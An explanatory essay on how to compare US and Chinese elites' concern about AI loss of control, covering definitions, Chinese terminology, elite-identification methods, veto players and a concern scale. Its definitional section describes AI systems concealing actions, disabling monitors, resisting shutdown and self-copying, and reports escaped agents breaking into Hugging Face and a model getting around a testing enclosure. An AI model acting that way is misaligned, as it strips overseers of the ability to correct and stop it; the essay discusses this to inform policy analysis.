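# Which elites to compare when judging whether the United States or China worries more about losing control of AI

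## What is being compared, and why the answer depends on who is asked

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's leading AI systems, and people in both countries have warned that such systems might one day escape human control. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk asked the AI industry to slow down, and President Donald Trump dismissed the idea two days later, according to Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026). China's president, Xi Jinping, said in July that AI should "always remain under human control", but his security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September about the danger that American models pose to Chinese infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). China therefore looks like the more worried country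 if we compare the two presidents, but the United States does if we compare Altman with Chen.

Those four men belong to different elite groups, meaning groups of people in one country who share a role in decisions about AI, such as its legislators or the heads of its leading AI companies. A judgment about "the Chinese" or "the Americans" therefore depends on which group is used to represent the country. It also depends on what counts as worry about control, because officials and journalists use "control" to refer to several different dangers.

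### Loss of control and its neighbours

Loss of control means that AI systems come to act outside human control, with no clear way to regain it. This definition follows *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda that grew out of a scientific meeting in Singapore. It suits a comparison of the two countries because senior scientists from both helped steer the document, including Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen from China. They took part as individuals, so their agreement does not bind any government.

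The definition covers a passive form and an active one. In the passive form, people hand over decisions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes how competition and growing trust lead organisations to delegate important decisions to AI, how those decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to check, and how oversight then stops working although no system resisted it. In the active form, a system works against the people overseeing it. It might conceal what it is doing, disable a monitor, resist shutdown or copy itself to other machines. A system could do these things without malice. The usual explanation is that a system pursuing almost any goal will do better if it keeps running, acquires resources and avoids interference.

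Many definitions are narrower or looser than this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science of AI risk, covers only the active form in its section on loss of control and discusses over-reliance on AI under human autonomy. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Under that wording, the loss need not last. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common definition in AI research or in other safety-critical industries, although a California statute and the European code both name the risk.

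The form of loss of control a researcher looks for can change the comparison. In May 2026, Chinese regulators issued guidelines for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and stated that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. This guards mainly against the passive form, so a researcher who looks only for fear that AI will rebel will miss it.

Severity also matters. Uuk and colleagues take three degrees from a review by Stix and colleagues: deviation, where the harm is small and easy to stop; bounded loss of control, where the harm is severe but people can still interrupt it; and strict loss of control, where the harm is severe and hard to interrupt. In July 2026 escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and in August the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around a British government testing enclosure, as The Straits Times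 reported. The systems evaded restrictions in both episodes, but neither was a loss of control in the full sense, because people still had some means of stopping them.

Experts disagree about how likely a full loss of control is. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others think AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch it first. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". That grade describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability. Comparing elites therefore shows how worried they are, not whether they are right.

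To tell loss of control from the dangers around it, it helps to ask who is steering the system:

- In misuse, a person is. A terrorist who gets weapons advice from a chatbot has a tool that works all too well.
- In most cyberattacks, a person picks the target and the AI does the work. The July break-in is an awkward case because the agents attacked after escaping, which makes it a cyberattack and a control failure at once.
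- In job loss, employers are. The systems do what the employers bought them to do.
- In threats to political stability, people usually spread the offending material, and the harm falls on a government's authority. Chen's warnings about hostile use of AI against political and ideological security, which Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) summarises, belong here.

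Chinese official categories do not always match these distinctions. China's first AI Safety Governance Framework, a guidance document from 2024, sorted dangers into inherent, application and derivative risks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the "derivative" group included job displacement, the electricity use of data centres and, at the extreme, self-aware AI beyond human control. Xi's July reference to "intrinsic and derivative risks" could, on its own, have meant any of these, so his separate remark about human control is better evidence of concern about losing control.

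### Two Chinese words that cause errors

The Chinese term for loss of control, *shikong* (失控), also describes skidding cars and runaway prices. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), a bilingual glossary from a university policy centre in Beijing, reports that Chinese literature has no established definition of the term as applied to AI. It distinguishes two senses: something stops running according to its rules or people's wishes, or people lose the ability to steer and manage it. An ordinary breakdown fits the first sense. Only the second comes close to the definition above, and only if people have no clear way to regain control.

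Chinese regulators have used the term across that whole range. In the May 2026 guidelines for agents, "operational loss of control" appears beside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities, which suggests something close to a malfunction. The second version of the governance framework, from September 2025, includes a risk of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) shows that the worry there is about extremists obtaining the knowledge, which makes it misuse. The same framework also uses the strong sense, in which an AI's intelligence leaps unexpectedly and it then gathers resources, replicates itself and seeks power. Counting *shikong* in official documents would therefore combine all three meanings.

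*Anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". English-speaking AI researchers generally use "safety" for harm that a system might cause and "security" for protecting the system from attack. *Anquan* appears twice in the title of one draft Chinese national standard. CSET's translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, renders it once as part of "cybersecurity" and once as "safety". The translators note that the standard deals mainly with output the Communist Party finds objectionable. A Chinese document on "AI safety" may therefore have little or nothing to do with AI escaping control.

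An invented sentence in the usual official style shows how translations can differ: 防范智能体失控，筑牢人工智能安全屏障. One competent translator might write "prevent AI agents from escaping human control and build a strong AI safety barrier", and another "prevent AI agents from malfunctioning and build a strong AI security barrier". The first translation adds a warning about runaway AI if the official meant only faulty software, and the second removes that warning if the official intended it.

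Chen's September essay is a milder, real example. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, uses "Security Barrier" in translating its title, while the state newspaper China Daily headlined its English report *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). "Control" in that headline means managing risks of any kind, but a hurried reader could take it to mean control over AI systems.

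The remedies a document proposes are often the most reliable guide to whether it is about loss of control or misuse. Framework 2.0 recommends "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations, which make most sense if the fear is that a system might not stop. It also recommends keeping sensitive weapons data out of training, which addresses misuse.

Specialists have argued over this ambiguity. In December 2024 leading Chinese AI companies signed a pledge whose Chinese title uses only *anquan*, while the English text refers to "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw in it a "surprising consensus" with Western developers on safeguards against catastrophe. Alex Colville, in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), called this an "imagined convergence". He pointed to a later set of official standards that lists 31 risks, starting with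 violations of "core socialist values", and noted that ten of the pledge's 17 signatories had contributed to them. The standards are good evidence of the regulator's priorities but weaker evidence of what the companies meant by the pledge, since a company can filter political speech for the regulator and also fear losing control of its models. Framework 2.0, published two months after Colville's article, covers both political content and loss of control.

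### The pooled claim, and what hangs on it

A pooled comparison mixes several elite groups into one national verdict. The pooled claim about AI comes in two opposite forms.

On one view, Beijing worries more than Washington. Supporters of this view can cite top-level Chinese texts. *AI Safety in China #20*, an issue of a specialist newsletter, noted that the government had for the first time spoken of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI, and interpreted the phrase as a sign of heightened concern. The contrast with Trump seems plain, since MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reported his comment that the dire warnings were exaggerated. Some headlines accidentally strengthen this impression. The title of Puel's *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA* (2026) refers to Xi's "great fear" of AI, but its summary concerns the need to preserve the Party's control, which is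 a different fear from losing control of AI.

The other form of the claim is that Beijing worries less, or about the wrong thing. The Open Forum article *‘AI safety’ also means protection from authoritarian abuse* argues that the Chinese government defines AI safety in a way that puts regime security above human wellbeing. Sheehan and Singer take Chinese concern about loss of control seriously, but judged in 2025 that Beijing gave development more weight than risk "in both rhetoric and practice".

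These observations can all be true, because they concern different people and different documents. Most of them don't cover Americans, so readers supply the American side of the comparison themselves. Their conclusion depends heavily on whether they think of Trump or a worried researcher at Anthropic.

The claim matters because it affects whether the two states could restrain each other. Suppose each government can either race ahead or hold back. A government that fears losing control of AI more than it fears coming second will prefer mutual restraint to a race. Its remaining worry is that the rival will cheat, which inspections and other checks can help with. A government without that fear will prefer to race whatever the rival does, and checks will not change its mind. Whether talks look worthwhile to each side therefore depends partly on how worried it thinks the other is. American officials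 may pass up an available agreement if they wrongly think their Chinese counterparts are indifferent, or count on restraint that never comes if they overestimate Chinese fear.

Each side already suspects the other. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026) reports that Trump said only China was happy about what he called a conspiracy against AI. China's *Global Times* described Anthropic's appeal for a slowdown as a "Cold War" tactic.

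*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), the first edition of the scientists' agenda, makes a more hopeful argument. It reasons that no country gains from AI accidents, and it compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but share safety information. The comparison works well for safety research that developers can share with little disadvantage to themselves. A slowdown is harder because a country could lose its lead. It also needs the consent of people with the power to order one, which agreement among scientists does not provide.

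### The groups, and how they fit together in China

A useful comparison keeps at least these groups apart:

- **National leaders:** the two presidents, and the officials and outlets that speak for them.
- **Legislators:** members of the US Congress and of China's National People's Congress.
- **Civilian regulators:** the agencies that write or enforce rules for AI outside the military.
- **Scientific advisers:** researchers whose advice reaches people in government.
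- **Frontier companies:** the heads of firms that build AI models at or near the most capable level.
- **Military and security services:** the armed forces, intelligence agencies and state security bodies.

In China these groups overlap more than the list suggests. The Communist Party directs the state, and its committees sit inside the ministries. Chen signed his essay as both minister and secretary of his ministry's Party committee. The main AI regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, is formally a civilian body, but Rebecca Arcesati, in Arcesati and Creemers' *Chinese Assessments of AI*, calls it the Party's "cyber watchdog".

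Companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek compete with one another and are not government departments, but they must file a model with the Cyberspace Administration and meet its standards before they can legally launch it. They also help write the rules. The acknowledgements of Framework 2.0 name Alibaba and Huawei alongside universities and research laboratories. Scientific advisers have their own routes into government. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) identifies Andrew Yao, former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and Xue Lan, an outside adviser to China's cabinet, as key figures in CnAISDA, a Chinese network for AI safety and development.

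This affects how strong each statement is as evidence. American company heads contradicted President Trump in public, so their views are separate from his. When a Chinese company repeats a regulator's language, an observer may be hearing one opinion twice. Still, the Chinese system as a whole shouldn't be treated as having a single view. Arcesati and Creemers describe a constant tension between officials' wish to develop AI and their wish to contain its risks, and different bodies have different shares of each task.

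An official who worries about the Party's rule can also worry about AI itself. Sheehan and Singer write of the Party's fear that AI could escape human, "and therefore the party's", control. Even an official who cares only about keeping the Party in power has good reason to fear a system that nobody can stop. But a chatbot that criticises the Party exactly as its developer intended raises only the political concern, because the developer is in full control of it.

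## Choosing the groups and finding each one's counterpart

The six groups above are one possible list, and any such list depends on an assumption about where power lies. Most people would include Xi Jinping and Sam Altman, but it is harder to decide whether to include a law professor in Beijing, a charitable foundation in California, or the nearly three thousand deputies of China's National People's Congress (NPC). American social scientists argued about the same problem in the 1950s, when they wanted to know who ran the United States and its cities. They developed three methods, and each gives a different list for AI.

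### Office, reputation and decisions

One method starts from the offices people hold. In *The Power Elite*, Mills (1956) argued that national power in America belonged to the people at the top of the state, the big corporations and the armed forces. He placed members of Congress below them, at the "middle levels of power". He thought advisers often guided the elite's thinking, but he did not count them as members. In his view, holding a top position mattered even if the holder did nothing, because a failure to act can have greater consequences than a decision.

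For AI, a researcher using this method would list the American president, the defense secretary, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the chief executives of companies such as OpenAI. The Chinese list would have the top Party leaders, the generals on the Central Military Commission and the heads of companies such as Alibaba. These lists are easy to check because organisations generally publish their leaders' names. But they leave out Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist who has warned about AI since leaving Google in 2023, because he holds no such office.

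People who hold a post also may not use the power that comes with it, as Hoffmann-Lange (2018) points out in *Methods of Elite Identification*. She also warns that if a researcher pools several sectors without weighting them by influence, the number of respondents from each sector determines the result. In a survey of fifty professors and five ministers, for example, the overall result would mostly reflect the professors' views.

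The reputational method identifies elites by asking well-placed people who matters. Hunter (1969) used it to study Atlanta in *Community Power Structure*, first published in 1953. According to Rice (1982), in *Who Rules in Local Communities*, Hunter collected lists of leaders from civic organisations, newspaper editors and others, then had a panel of judges choose the top names. Hunter found that a small, stable group ran the city largely out of public view. Critics objected that Hunter had measured opinions about power rather than power itself.

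If we asked people in Washington who matters on AI, they would probably name Hinton and perhaps a few wealthy donors, whom the first method misses. Asking about China is more likely to go wrong, because foreigners would tend to name people they had met at conferences, such as Andrew Yao or Fu Ying, and overlook the officials who draft rules and seldom travel. Hoffmann-Lange notes that in a complex national system, people mostly know who matters in their own field. A reputational list therefore needs informants from many fields, and for China those informants need to be Chinese.

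Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, rejected both methods. In 1958 he called it "remarkable and indeed astounding" that neither Mills nor Hunter had seriously tested their claims against specific cases (quoted in Domhoff, *Power Structure Research and the Hope for Democracy*). For *Who Governs?* (1961), his study of New Haven, Connecticut, Dahl used interviews and public records to try to identify everyone who took part in decisions about party nominations, urban redevelopment and public education between 1955 and 1959, according to *Democracy's Power Structure*, a review of the book. Influence turned out to be specialised, and Hoffmann-Lange reports that only three of the 50 top leaders had successfully started or vetoed policies in more than one field.

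For AI, this method would identify the White House advisers behind the 2022 controls on chip exports to China, and the officials, scholars and companies that shaped China's 2023 rules on chatbots. It would miss people who keep a question from coming up for decision, an objection that Rice attributes to the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz. This gap is serious when studying loss of control, because many of the relevant restraints were never adopted. When China put off its plan for a comprehensive AI law, there was no vote to study and no public list of the people who had wanted to wait.

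Researchers disagree about how much the choice of method matters. Domhoff cites a study of Dallas in which all three methods led to the same conclusion. Hoffmann-Lange describes less agreement between methods, including in a study of Indonesia that compared a list of office-holders with a list of people whose names often appeared together in newspapers. Only 22% of the office-holders were on the newspaper list, which had more than twice the proportion of business and military figures as the office-holder list. National AI policy is more like the Indonesian case than the Dallas one, so picking "Chinese elites" or "American elites" from press quotations is likely to produce a skewed sample.

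### Name the decision first

If influence is as specialised as Dahl found, it is better to start with a particular decision and ask which groups can make, block or shape it, rather than looking for a general AI elite.

*Decision Making in Political Systems*, by the political scientist George Tsebelis (1995), offers a test for who can block a policy. It defines a veto player as a person or body that must agree before the status quo can change. A body with many members, such as a legislature, agrees by majority vote. Veto players can be institutional or partisan, meaning political parties. An American federal law needs the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president, unless two-thirds of both chambers override the president. In China, the constitution points to the National People's Congress (NPC) as the veto player, but the Communist Party's leadership holds the most important veto.

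Under this definition, a change needs the consent of every veto player, so a single refusal can prevent it. If the change is a restraint, such as a treaty or a law, the least worried veto player may decide the outcome. A frightened Senate, for example, cannot make an indifferent president sign a treaty. If the change is a risky step, such as releasing a model, one worried veto player can stop it. The same person's fear can therefore be decisive in one case and nearly irrelevant in another, which comparisons of worry often overlook.

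The table applies the rule to four decisions. The groups under "make or block" have a formal or practical veto, while those under "shape" have to persuade someone who does. CAC stands for the Cyberspace Administration of China.

| Decision | United States: make or block | United States: shape | China: make or block | China: shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A binding US-China agreement | President; two-thirds of voting senators if it is a treaty | State and Treasury departments, intelligence agencies, companies, scientists | Xi and the top Party leadership; the NPC's Standing Committee for formal ratification | Foreign ministry, security services, scientists in unofficial talks |
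| A domestic law on advanced AI | House, Senate and president | Companies, donors, think tanks, federal agencies | Top Party leadership; the State Council (cabinet), which prepares the draft; the NPC, which passes it | CAC and other ministries, scholars, companies |
| A company's choice to delay a model | Chief executive and board | Investors, staff, rivals, large customers | Chief executive and board; CAC, which can hold up a public launch | Investors, staff, rivals, local authorities |
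| A military's choice to delegate to AI | President and defense secretary; Congress, through laws and budgets | Commanders, contractors, military lawyers | Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs | Commanders, military research institutes, defence firms |

The table lists no scientist as someone who can make or block a decision, although many of the best-known warnings come from scientists. Their influence depends on whom they persuade. Numerical weights, covered in a later section, are one way to express such differences in influence.

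Some entries require a choice between institutions. An American president can make an international agreement without the Senate, but a successor can usually drop it more easily than a treaty. Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, which shows how quickly one president can undo another's policy. In China, regulators can bind companies without a new law, so a researcher interested in actual constraints should often look at the CAC's regulations rather than wait for the NPC to pass a law.

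A delayed model release in China is also ambiguous, because the company may have held the model back or CAC may not have cleared it. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) reports that CAC's audits focused strongly on how models answer politically sensitive questions. A delay over those answers would not be evidence of fear of losing control of AI.

### How ideas reach the people who decide

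To choose among the groups that shape decisions, we need to know how an idea travels from a scholar or company into policy. For China, a good starting point is Sheehan (2023), in *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, which describes a "policy funnel" with four layers:

1. Something changes in the world, such as the release of ChatGPT.
2. Xi's priorities and Party ideology determine whether the change counts as a problem, and of what kind.
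3. Scholars, scientists, journalists and companies argue about what to do. Sheehan calls this layer the "world of ideas".
4. Party and state bodies, which compete with one another, turn some of the proposals into rules.

Proposals move back and forth between the layers, and the final rule can be broader than the concern that prompted it. China's 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms began with the Party's alarm that ByteDance's apps determined what news people saw. By the time CAC finished it, academics and journalists had documented how algorithms created dangerous conditions for food-delivery workers, and the regulation included protections for them. Companies can also shape the language. Tencent popularised the bland term "deep synthesis" as a replacement for "deepfakes", and regulators adopted it.

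The 2023 rules on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, show the later stages more clearly. CAC's April draft required developers to ensure the truth and accuracy of their training data, which was close to impossible. According to Singer and Sheehan, scholars held roundtables and published suggested changes, while Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The final version in July adopted many of the suggestions. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, signed it second, after CAC. Outsiders can learn a good deal by comparing a draft with the final text, and also from the list of signatories, because signature order is one measure of a ministry's influence in China.

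Concern about loss of control seems to have taken a similar path. Singer and Sheehan write that "AI safety" in China largely meant controlling content until late 2022. Senior academics with close government ties then began to speak about catastrophic risks, including loss of human control, and in July 2024 a major Party meeting called for a system to supervise AI safety. This order of events fits Sheehan's model but does not prove that the academics caused the Party's decision.

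Xi's role may have grown since Sheehan described the funnel. In 2023, Sheehan saw little sign that Xi was managing AI rules in detail, the way he had managed China's Covid policy. Xi set the general direction, and he was already a veto player wherever his view was known because no decision would contradict it. In 2026 he spoke directly about human control of AI, which gives officials more to follow.

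In the United States, money and appointments play a larger visible role. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes one route that began with Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes and now called Coefficient Giving. It funded the think tanks CSET and RAND, as well as a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. People from these circles also entered government. Transformer cites reporting by *WIRED* that traced the 2022 chip controls to several people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, including Jason Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan.

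After Trump returned to office, a different network gained access. His early AI appointees included David Sacks, Sriram Krishnan and Michael Kratsios, who had ties to investors such as Peter Thiel and Andreessen Horowitz or to the AI company Scale AI. Leading the Future, a political fund launched by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz, raised more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, and the Transformer article argues against the idea of a race with China, so its account of who worked where is more reliable than its judgement of anyone's motives.

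The American route can change abruptly with an election. The White House advisers of 2025 were different people from those of 2024, with different backgrounds and ideas about advanced AI, so a comparison has to give a date for the group as well as a name. China's ministries also gain and lose influence, as NDRC's rise shows, but the Party remains in charge.

An American company that fails to persuade the White House can turn to Congress, state governments or voters. A Chinese company can look for a more sympathetic ministry, but it cannot campaign for a different government. Its efforts to influence policy will leave fewer public traces, so a researcher who counts only public campaigning will underestimate them.

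### Where the counterparts fail to match

A group's counterpart is the group in the other country that does the most similar job, and titles are a poor guide to it. Even the two governments had trouble matching counterparts when they held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The United States included some of its most technical AI specialists in its delegation, while China sent a team focused more on foreign affairs. Singer and Sheehan report that the Chinese side had other priorities and that the talks stalled. Anyone who concluded from that meeting that Chinese elites cared less about AI safety would have been comparing diplomats with technical experts.

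The presidents are the easiest pair to match, but their powers differ. Xi leads the Party and the armed forces as well as the state. Trump commands the American armed forces, but Congress and the courts can block him. Xi's settled view therefore comes closer than Trump's to being his country's policy.

The NPC is the most misleading match because it looks like Congress on an organisation chart. American legislators write their own bills, question officials in public and sometimes defeat a president's plans. The full NPC meets for only a week or two each year and passes laws that other bodies have largely prepared. In June 2023 the State Council announced that it would begin work on a draft AI law for the NPC. Singer and Sheehan attribute the later delay to a wider shift towards economic development and don't mention opposition among the deputies. Congress's nearest counterpart in writing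 binding rules for AI is CAC together with the ministries that sign its regulations, but no Chinese body shares Congress's role of challenging the national leader in public.

Chinese regulators are difficult to pair with American ones. The Cyberspace Administration of China's core task is to control online content, and the First Amendment would forbid an American agency from doing much of that. The National Development and Reform Commission has no close American equivalent. It makes more sense to match organizations by task, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, even if a regulator does the task in one country and a laboratory does it in the other.

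Prominent scientists often have different relationships to the state. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* profiles three senior researchers. Huang Tiejun chairs the Beijing Academy of AI, and Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, both state-backed institutions. Zhang Bo is at Tsinghua University and is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products and so benefits when people take AI risks seriously.

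People usually compare them with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI. Both have spent most of their careers in Canada, and neither is an American official, so they can criticise Washington without risking a government post. The head of an American national laboratory would be a better match for Huang or Zhou. Bengio and Yao are a reasonable pair for comparing eminent scientists, since both have won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. But Bengio's opinions are not evidence of what American officials think.

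Company heads do similar work in both countries but under very different political limits. An American chief executive can contradict the president and pay for a campaign against a bill. In China, Singer and Sheehan relay reports that provincial authorities screened potential investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders, and that some DeepSeek employees handed over their passports because they might know state secrets. They suggest that Chinese companies, which once had considerable freedom over their own safety policies, may now hesitate to depart from what the Party seems to want. The companies also have unequal resources, so a delay that one could absorb might ruin another. According to Transformer, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI has raised around $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

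China's Ministry of State Security, headed by Chen Yixin, combines foreign intelligence with domestic counterintelligence, jobs that the CIA and the FBI mainly split between them. China's armed forces formally answer to the Party, so a Chinese general's statement has a political standing that an American general's lacks.

A few groups have no counterpart in the other country. Coefficient Giving can fund research on catastrophic risk, train people to work on it and help them into government posts, and no Chinese donor is known to do the same on a similar scale. A matched comparison, which compares each group only with its counterpart, should report such groups separately. Pairing Coefficient Giving with the nearest Chinese organisation would produce a national difference just because only one country has this kind of donor.

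## Judging whether a public statement shows real concern

After choosing which elites to compare, we still have to judge how worried they are, and most of the evidence comes from speeches and documents. People have many reasons to talk about losing control of AI. A minister who says that humans must stay in charge may be afraid, or may just be repeating the president. We therefore need a fixed way to grade what someone said, and a separate way to judge how much it reveals about their concern.

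### The concern scale

The concern scale runs from 0 to 4 and rates what people say and do about losing control of AI. It was created for this reference and is not an established measure.

| Step | What the speaker does | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ignores or dismisses the risk | Did the speaker have a clear occasion to discuss loss of control, and either skip it or call it unfounded? |
| 1 | Names it among other risks | Could an editor delete the mention without changing the argument or the recommendations? |
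| 2 | Calls it serious or makes it a principle | Does the speaker single it out, or lay down a rule such as "humans must keep control", without saying who should do what? |
| 3 | Treats it as a priority and urges specific action | Could an outsider check a year later whether the right people had done it? |
| 4 | Has accepted a real cost to reduce it | Has the speaker or the speaker's organisation already given up money, time, power or a technical lead, mainly for this reason? |

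Step 0 applies only when the speaker had an occasion to discuss loss of control. A general who never mentions it in a speech about recruitment gets no score, rather than a 0. Step 4 requires the speaker to have already given something up, because an unworried person can easily make a speech but has little reason to give up a lead. Asking rivals to stop, or promising to stop if they do, is still step 3, so the American chief executives' call for a slowdown would not reach step 4 by itself.

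Suppose a deputy minister tells a conference, "AI brings fraud, job losses and the danger that systems escape human control. The last is the gravest, and people must always have the final say. We support international efforts to prevent it." The first sentence alone would earn a 1. The second raises the score to 2 because it singles out loss of control and states a principle. The third sounds like action, but the score stays at 2 because nobody could check later whether the ministry had "supported efforts".

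The statement would reach 3 if the minister had added that, from March, every developer must show independent testers that it can shut down a model before it may release that model. It would reach 4 if the ministry then held back its own flagship model for four months because the model failed that test. A four-month delay caused by a chip shortage would not count.

The steps are in order but not evenly spaced. People also differ in what they can give up. A president can delay a national programme, while a scientist may have little to sacrifice except a career, so a scientist at step 3 may be just as worried as the leaders of a company at step 4.

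### Ranking Chinese sources

The same sentence is stronger evidence of Chinese policy in a Party decision than in a newspaper column. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) explains a ranking by two American analysts, Alice Miller and Michael Swaine. Their basic rule is that the authority of a comment depends on the issuer's place in the official hierarchy. Applied to AI, the rule gives roughly this order, starting with the most authoritative:

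1. A speech by Xi or another top leader.
2. A Party document, such as a Central Committee decision.
3. An article in a Party journal or newspaper, such as *Qiushi* or the *People's Daily*.
4. A ministry text, such as a regulation or a set of guidelines.
5. A state tabloid, such as *Global Times*.
6. An individual scholar's article or interview.

The order of the top two depends on whose view is being judged. Howard Wang (2025) writes in *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* that leaders give the most policymaking authority to documents they have approved collectively. The report to a Party Congress, for example, takes about a year to draft and attracts several thousand suggested revisions. A Party document is therefore better evidence than a speech of what the leadership has agreed, though a speech better shows Xi's own emphasis.

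A statement's rank also differs from its legal force. A *Qiushi* essay may come closer to the leadership's thinking than a regulation from the CAC, the main AI regulator, even though only the regulation binds companies. Framework 2.0, the safety framework that Sheehan and Singer analysed, ranks low among ministry-level statements because it is technical guidance from a standards body.

Foreign journalists often misread China's tabloids. In 2016 *The Guardian* relied on a *Global Times* editorial to report that "state media" wanted China to plan to take Taiwan by force. The *People's Daily* owns *Global Times*, but Miller regards it as a commercial product with no authority. Its articles still show which opinions the government tolerates. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in *Global Times* in September, quotes Chinese experts who saw both sides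 of the American slowdown debate as attempts to contain China. The foreign ministry's dismissal of the slowdown as "fearmongering", reported in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026), is much better evidence of the government's position.

A text's format and byline can raise or lower its authority. In the *People's Daily*, editorials rank above articles by the paper's "commentator", which rank above ordinary articles. The Hoover Institution's *“Core” Leaders, “Authoritative Persons,” and Reform Pushback* examines a case in which the paper ran a long piece on economic policy by "An Authoritative Person". Specialists do not always agree on how much authority a byline carries. Howard Wang treats articles by "Zhong Sheng", a pen name that sounds like "voice of China", as authoritative, while Swaine came to see them as non-authoritative, though more important than an ordinary academic's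 article.

Appearing in a prominent outlet can raise a scholar's standing. In January 2026 the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence") (Peng and Zeng 2026), a conversation between one of its commentators and Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The newspaper evidently considered the subject fit for its readers, but Zeng appeared under his own name and title, so the opinions he gave were his own.

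For the same reason, a signed article in an official journal may not be policy. Howard Wang gives the example of Qu Qingshan, head of the Party's history research office, who published an account of the "Chinese Dream" in *Beijing Daily* in 2015. Qu was almost certainly an authority on the subject, and top leaders may well have agreed with him. But he signed the article himself, and the newspaper answered to the city's Party committee, so readers could take it only as one influential person's view. Chen Yixin, the security minister, ranks much higher, but his September essay on AI is similar. Lee notes that it appeared in a magazine affiliated with the CAC. The essay is strong evidence of what Chen cares about, but it does not commit the CAC or the Party leadership. jacquesthibs (2026) points out in *Trump on superintelligence* that some readers may see even *Qiushi*'s November essay on AI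 and human survival as only the journal's own view.

Such an article is more likely to reflect policy if its wording later appears in higher-ranking texts, which can take years. Deng Xiaoping's judgment that "peace and development" were the theme of the times appeared in a Party communiqué in 1978, but leaders kept arguing about it, and it entered a Party Congress report only in 1987.

Counting words is a poor way to judge concern. Analysts emphasized that "security" appeared 91 times in the 2022 Party Congress report, up from 54 in the previous one. But Howard Wang argues that how often a word appears in one document is weak evidence of priorities, and that the spread of a set phrase from one official body to another is more informative.

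The ranking has limits for AI. 88 Bar's *Decoding the ‘voice of China’ through media reports* warns that Miller and Swaine devised it for China's relations with the United States, not for domestic issues. AI is an issue in both areas. The ranking also concerns how well a text represents the leadership, so an interview with a scientist is better evidence of what Chinese scientists think than a Party document is.

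### What distorts statements in China

Chinese censors remove some pessimistic statements about AI. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) reports that they deleted posts about self-driving car crashes, and that state media compared worries about taxi drivers' jobs to the Luddite movement. Yaqiu Wang's *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026) reports that the authorities deleted posts by Lao Dongyan and suspended her account. Lao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, had criticised facial recognition and a planned national system of online identification.

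Chinese outlets seem to publish warnings about runaway AI more readily than criticism of China. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) examined 61 Chinese pieces about four Western essays on advanced AI, including one by Dario Amodei. About 85% summarised the essays neutrally, but the pieces tended to omit criticism of China. Only 43% mentioned US-China competition, although it was central to all four essays. One financial outlet translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that named the Communist Party as a threat. The study attributes most of these omissions to writers and editors censoring themselves. In September the website of *Guangming Daily*, a Party newspaper, also reran a report on Anthropic researchers' fears that AI could destroy humanity (translated by Cowhig).

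Censorship alone doesn't explain why Chinese elites sound calmer about loss of control. But the pieces in the study mostly relay foreigners' warnings about AI in general. A Chinese scientist who said that Beijing's own AI programme was slipping out of control would be criticising the state, and the study doesn't show whether such a statement could be published.

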